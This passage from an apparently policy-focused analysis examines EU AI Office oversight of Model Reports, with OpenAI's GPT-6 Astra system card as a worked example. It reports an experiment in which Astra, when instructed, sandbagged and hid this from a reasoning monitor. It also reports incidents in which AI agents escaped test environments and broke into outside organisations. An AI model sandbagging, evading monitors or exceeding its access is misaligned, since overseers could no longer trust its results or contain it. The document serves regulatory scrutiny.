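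| 3 Security mitigations | At least in part | Encrypted model files, tighter access and stricter isolation |
| 4 Plans for the next six months | Omits | The overview promises more work on monitoring but does not describe future versions |

OpenAI's Model Report for Astra is not public and may contain everything the card leaves out. The marks therefore show what a reader can learn from the card, not whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. Nobody outside the company can tell from a card whether it contains "all results", because they cannot see whether a test was omitted.

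The card describes scoring in enough detail for readers to recalculate some of the results. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge usually learned in a laboratory. Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an expert baseline. But it also declined to answer many questions fully, and the score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as a success, the method Martino Lena discusses. The difference implies that Astra declined about 16 questions and got about 86% of the others right, so it would beat the expert baseline whether refusals are counted as successes or excluded. A card that gave only the 63% would have been as misleading as the thin entry for the invented test.

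However, 90% is only an upper bound. OpenAI could have measured the score more directly with a helpful-only version of the model, so an official could fairly ask why it relied on adjusted scores for a test that produced so many refusals.

OpenAI gives the least detail about elicitation. It tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and warns that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do. An official can't learn from this what testers did in any particular test or how long they spent on it. One sentence covering every test would be a weak answer in a Model Report.

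The card is unusually open about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. OpenAI then told it to hide this from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

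That finding makes every low score in the card less reliable, including Astra's score on the one biology test for novice-level help where it fell below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI had to ask Astra to underperform, so the finding doesn't show that it does so unprompted. When OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was reading the reasoning, the monitor caught about as many failures as before. A Model Report would have to account for this evidence in its safety margin.

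The outside evaluation has similar limits. UK AISI ran four tests of how easy it is to monitor Astra's reasoning but could not complete the tests in which the model acts on its own over many steps. It reported that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis, and that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyber-attacks. The Model Report's entry under point 1(g) should show how many days the evaluators had.

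### Could one document serve all three purposes?

California makes this easy. If a company includes the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, it has complied. The Code doesn't mention system cards, but a company could send the AI Office its card and attach a confidential annex. For the biological risks in the Astra card, the annex would need at least:

- five random samples from each relevant test
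- the elicitation methods for each test
- an estimate of the probability and severity of harm
- the time, access and computing power that each team of testers had
- the company's plans for the model over the next six months.

The full Model Report would also need a safety margin, the conditions that would overturn the company's justification, and evaluation results for manipulation. A company that had done the work could write these additions quickly, so a developer that publishes detailed system cards has little reason to call the report a large extra burden.

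A link to the system card is not enough, because companies edit their cards. OpenAI changed the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September, correcting health scores that came from a faulty test setup, removing a plot comparing models, and adding appendices on other products. OpenAI's change log is good practice, but an official who followed the link in October would read a different document from the one published at release. The company should send a dated copy and treat any correction that materially affects its reasons for accepting the risk as grounds for an update.

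A system card's summary could also serve as the public summary under Measure 10.2. OpenAI published the seven-point overview from the Astra card separately as *Safety overview* (2026). It covers cyber capability, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, and describes safeguards for several of these. But none of the seven points gives the result for biological risk, although OpenAI treats Astra as having "High" biological capability. A summary of the risk assessment's results should probably include at least a sentence on each of the four specified risks.

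### How much were companies already publishing in 2025?

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for industry precedent for the measures in the safety section of the Code's March 2025 draft. It uses public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, it quotes relevant passages from at least five companies.

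The finding matters for the argument about burden because it is harder to call a measure unworkable when five developers have published something about it. CSET's view that the chapter sets a standard far beyond current practice can still be true, because a sentence about outside testing in a company's framework is a precedent for outside testing, but not for giving evaluators 20 business days and a version of the model without safeguards.

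Stelling and colleagues are careful about what their method can support. They stress that the report does not indicate legal compliance, and they take no position on what companies or the Code should do. There are other reasons for caution:

- A quote shows what a company wrote, not what it did. Some companies may also do more than they publish.
- Five companies out of more than a dozen may still be a minority.
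- The study appeared on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code, but it used the March draft. It therefore offers little help on the five random samples, a later addition and the requirement that departs furthest from public practice.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) similarly compared eight developers' frameworks with the final Code's measures on release decisions and responsibility for risk. It lists framework documents for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Three of the listed documents date from after the Code's publication. Meta's is dated 14 July 2025, four days before the company announced that it would not sign.

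AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025 that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks specified in the Code. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. OpenAI's Astra card suggests that this gap has not closed completely, since the three categories that OpenAI assesses for severe harm are cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. As a Signatory, OpenAI must assess manipulation for the AI Office, so officials may know more about that risk than the public does.

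Some practices have improved. OpenAI's card for o3 used the easier format of the Virology Capabilities Test, but the Astra card uses the format SecureBio recommends and gives the expert baseline. The 36 virologists in that baseline averaged 22%, OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, and Astra scored 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as successes. Readers can compare that 56% with o3's 44% on SecureBio's version, though differences in prompts or tools may explain part of the gain.

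The Astra card is no more specific about elicitation than the OpenAI documents that the Future of Life Institute examined ten months earlier. SB 53 is unlikely to change this, because it requires only summaries of assessments and results. If the detail exists anywhere outside OpenAI, it is probably in the Model Report.

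## What has been reported so far, and can the AI Office check it?

No company appears to have published a full Model Report since the duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced how many it has received. Model releases allow a rough estimate of how many were due. Between September 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic released at least five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If it sold them all in the EU and trained each one separately, it owed five Model Reports. If some came from the same main training run, it owed fewer reports and more updates.

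Between four and seven Signatories probably have models with systemic risk. If each released two to five new models in that period, the AI Office should hold between 8 and 35 Model Reports, plus updates. The number could be lower, because versions built on a training run from before August 2025 may not need a report until August 2027. The Commission also had no enforcement powers in the first year, so a company that filed late risked little.

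### What companies have published about their reporting

Just before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, an account of how its work fits the Code. The statement lists "model reporting" among the decisions that the company's safety frameworks guide, along with risk assessment, safeguards, security and incident response. Daws (2026) covered it on 31 July in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The statement's general reference to model reporting doesn't establish which Model Reports OpenAI has filed, or when.

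The statement refers to a longer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework in the EU. Measure 10.2 asks Signatories to publish, where necessary, a summary of their Framework and a summary of each Model Report. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only the first, and it can't replace the second because it contains no results for any particular model.

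The document does show that OpenAI's process covers all four of the Code's specified risks, including harmful manipulation, which is not among the three categories of severe harm in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published safety frameworks, and some of them publish detailed system cards. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the companies' Model Reports to the AI Office are complete or on time. They also can't be sure that Mistral AI has a model that needs a report.

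### The first formal requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he probably saw the requests himself. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's account, gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

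Reports also differ on how many companies received requests. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Mondaq gives "more than 30" for the requests about copyright and training data alone. In remarks that appear in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and a second group of about 20 received questions about copyright. Her figures add up to roughly Borak's total, so they are more likely to be right than Mondaq's.

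Only the group of about ten matters for Model Reports. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The group probably included companies that haven't signed the Code. It is larger than the number of Signatories that probably have models with systemic risk, and the Office left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

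The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24 and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. TVN24's account doesn't make clear whether the Chinese companies received the safety questions or the copyright questions.

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed three topics the Office had asked about: "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). All three partly overlap with the Model Report.

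| Topic of the request | Where a Signatory's Model Report should cover it | What the report might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of | Security mitigations (Measure 7.3, point 3) and the results on loss of control | How the company contains models during testing, since the security rules mainly protect the model's parameters |
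| External evaluation | Evaluators' reports and access (Measures 7.3 and 7.4) | A risk that no outsider tested, if outsiders tested others |
| Monitoring of use | The model's uses (Measure 7.1) | How the company collects and analyses data on use after release |

At the Signatory Taskforce meeting of 17 July, the Office explained that analysis of real use can be part of monitoring after release and can inform several steps of the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin. Five weeks later, it formally asked companies how they monitor use.

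The Commission had promised Signatories fewer requests for information than other companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code and each received one. The public record doesn't show whether their Model Reports had too little detail, or whether the reports were good and the Office wanted facts about containment that the Code doesn't clearly require.

A model provider that ignores an information request from the Office, or answers it incorrectly or incompletely, risks a fine up to the Act's maximum for model providers. The document's title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that an answer is optional. Mondaq explains that companies may decline "simple" requests about certain AI systems, though they can be fined for a misleading reply. Requests to model providers instead come under Article 91, and Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that these would become mandatory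 in August.

The AI Office can use Article 91 requests to strengthen voluntary reporting. A Signatory that leaves a bad result out of its Model Report breaks a voluntary commitment. If the Office then asks under Article 91 for a list of every evaluation of the model, and the company leaves the result out again, it can be fined for that answer alone. It would make sense for the Office to make this request whenever it receives a Model Report.

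The AI Office sent the companies guidance on external evaluations along with its questions, according to TVN24. Virkkunen said advanced models are now so hard to assess that evaluators need great expertise and enough time. If the guidance sets a minimum period, it could settle whether the Code's 20 business days are an expectation or only an example. The answer would matter a good deal to evaluators who have had three working days with a model.

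### What has followed

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin, who summarises the Euronews report but had not independently verified it, adds that both companies had already voluntarily given the Office documents, which the Office judged insufficient before it sent its requests.

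This is the best public evidence that officials read what companies send and are willing to find it inadequate. But the documents may have been accounts of the two incidents rather than Model Reports. It is also unclear whether the requests about the incidents were the August ones or later ones. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), published on 14 September, links the formal requests to several incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models used websites and communication channels that internal rules prohibited.

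The legal dispute concerns the Act's exemption for research and testing. Lawyers told Euronews that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, also argue that the rules don't cover the testing phase, and they want the EU to close the gap. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagrees. He told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

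Measure 7.6 of the Code offers a way around part of this dispute. A serious incident or near miss can oblige a Signatory to update the Model Report for a model it already sells, even if it involved only a similar model. The July attack therefore gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a reason to re-examine their reports on released models with similar abilities. An official could check in an afternoon whether they did, by looking for a version dated after July with the incident in its changelog, but an outsider can't.

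By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced the outcome of either case, and no fine was publicly known. Three months without an announcement is normal for an investigation of this kind. Before it can impose a fine, the Commission has to send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond.

### Are there enough people to read the reports?

Public counts of the AI Office's staff differ. Before August 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission announced 38 additional people at the end of July. In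 October, AFP put the total at around 125. The sources may count contractors differently, or the Office may not have filled the new posts yet.

Benifei told AFP that staffing is nowhere near enough to match the risks. Whether it is enough to check Model Reports depends on how thoroughly officials check them. Suppose ten companies each send four documents a year, counting both reports and updates, and each document covers 12 evaluations. That makes 480 evaluations a year. If an official needs 20 minutes to read one sample properly, the reading time would be:

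| What officials read | Hours per year | Full-time staff, at 1,700 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Five samples from every evaluation | 800 | About half a person |
| 299 samples from two tests of deception or similar behaviour in each document | About 8,000 | About 5 |
| 299 samples from every evaluation | About 48,000 | About 28 |

Reading 299 samples gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of runs. Reading everything at that depth would occupy more than half of the safety unit, which also has to answer questions, run investigations and write guidance. Reading only the samples that companies send anyway takes very little time, and the unit could also manage the middle option. So the Office seems to have enough people to check the reports selectively, provided they include people with the right expertise, since few officials can tell from a transcript whether a virology answer would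 actually help someone.

The AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who specialises in the safety and verification of AI systems, as Lead Scientific Adviser. His remit includes model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks include advising on evaluation methods and alerting the Office to systemic risks.

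The panel should be able to judge a Model Report. Its members, listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the chapter that requires the reports, and specialists in cyber offence and risk assessment. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, monitoring models' reasoning, and models that improve themselves. It held a regular meeting on 23 November, the first at which members met in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

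The Commission's description of the panel does not mention access to Model Reports. Members have signed confidentiality declarations, so the Office could presumably show them the reports. Without that access, they can advise on how to read evaluations in general but can't identify the weak step in a particular one.

### Can the Office test a model itself?

Reading can reveal that a report is unclear or inconsistent. Testing the model is the only way to find out that a well-written report is wrong, and since August the Commission has had strong powers to do so. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, sets out what the Commission may demand when it evaluates a model under Article 92 of the Act:

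- access through the normal programming interface or inside the company
- the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while officials interact with it
- any level of access that the company's own employees have, or more.

The provider may not impose restrictions that substantially hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would let the company trace what officials do. This access goes well beyond what outside evaluators usually get. Access to a model's parameters and internals belongs to the highest level on the three-level scale of Charnock and colleagues.

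Suppose the company in the invented virology test had sent its thin entry, with a score of 26%. Officials could obtain the 120 questions and a version of the model without refusals, then run the test with their own prompts. If the model scored 48%, the 22-point gap would be about 3.6 times its standard error, too large to put down to chance. The company would have to explain why officials got a much higher score from its model in much less time.

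The Commission still lacks some of the equipment to do this. In September, etailment reported, citing the German technology site Heise, that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* describes a planned call to build EU capacity for evaluating models, which would be operational by 2027. For now, the Office depends partly on contractors, such as the consortium developing its biological tests.

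The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, either from a list drawn up after an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with the provider in question or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This rule affects many of the most experienced evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which all work with OpenAI or Anthropic. A contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but providers may submit reasoned comments on the choice of expert, so a company that wanted to delay an evaluation would have grounds to object.

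The Commission could ease this problem by asking panel members who work at universities to lead an evaluation, with commercial evaluators supporting them. But academics with several free weeks and the engineering skill to run a modern test are also scarce.

A legal right to the parameters of an American model may be of little use if the US government objects. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again, and that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

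The delay over Mythos came before the Commission could compel access, so it is weak evidence of how well a formal demand would work. The remark about dependence is more worrying, because no regulation or test environment would fix that dependence. In that situation, the Model Report may be the most detailed evidence officials get about a model, and its five random samples would matter more than their small number suggests.

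### The Commission's guidance on the Code

Officials will find it easier to call a Model Report incomplete if the Commission has first explained what a complete one contains. On 28 October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret Commitment 8 of the safety chapter. Under that commitment, a Signatory must decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

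It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that is where the need for clarification is greatest, and it works in three steps:

1. It analyses the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the Measure, taking account of general principles of EU law such as proportionality.
2. It compares the Measure with good practice in other industries where safety is critical.
3. It turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

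The study has some use for checking Model Reports. A Signatory must divide responsibility into four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the division in its Framework. An official can then check whether the people in each role took part in the release decision described in the Model Report. If the Framework gives oversight to a board committee but the report mentions only the head of product, the report does not show that the company followed its Framework.

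The study doesn't interpret Commitment 7, and its abstract mentions no companion study on Model Reports or evaluations. Such a study would be more valuable than this one, because Commitment 7 leaves at least as much open. A checklist for point 1(e) of Measure 7.3 would do much to solve the lack of a common format. It would not be binding, but a company that ignored it would be expected to explain why.

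The AI Office has so far worked on evaluations through workshops. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on one about the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, and the Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to another on embedded evaluations. Both subjects bear directly on Measure 7.4, under which a Signatory has to justify its choice of evaluator.

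### What secrecy gains and what it costs

Confidential reports can show a regulator things no company would publish, such as its defences and its plans for the next six months. Confidentiality should also make companies more candid, though perhaps less than one might hope. According to cash.ch, Commissioner Virkkunen said in the autumn that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But Measure 7.3 requires a company to report the risk from its fully elicited model, which may well be very dangerous without its safeguards. A company that has heard the remark might describe that risk in softer words, even though it is what officials most need to know. The Office could counter this by saying clearly that a frank account of what a model can do, together with good evidence for the safeguards, will not count against the company.

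The argument against keeping the reports secret is that outsiders can't tell whether they are complete or whether anyone acts on them. Reed and colleagues and METR have found weaknesses in other documents that companies wrote about their models, but they can't examine a Model Report unless the company shares it. The Commission says its rules have already forced providers to hand over information, but Regnier declined to give AFP any details.

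Completeness is hard even for officials to judge, because a test that a company leaves out leaves no trace in the report. They do have several ways to look for one:

- They can compare the report with the system card and with anything outside evaluators have published.
- They can ask for the company's documentation under Measure 10.1 and look for tests that the report omits.
- They can run their own tests, as in the virology example.
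- They may hear from staff through the Office's whistleblower tool, which people who work with model providers can use confidentially.

The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of these, because an engineer who ran a test knows it happened. Outsiders can use only the system card and the published evaluations, and they have no report to compare them with.

On balance, the confidential report is the better way to find out what a model can do, if the Office uses its powers to check it. Secrecy does the most harm by hiding whether the Office does so. If officials put an alarming report aside for fear of a trade dispute, the public record would look the same as if they had read it closely and found nothing wrong.

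These arguments justify keeping the contents of the reports secret, but they are much weaker reasons to hide how many reports there are and what the Office does with them. Once a year the Office could publish the number of Model Reports it received, how many arrived late, how many lacked an outside evaluator for at least one of the four specified risks, how often it asked for more samples, and how many results it tested itself. With so few companies filing, a journalist might guess which one was late. That would embarrass the company, but it would reveal no trade secret and help no attacker. Signatories could also announce the date and version number of each Model Report they file, since nothing in the Code stops them.
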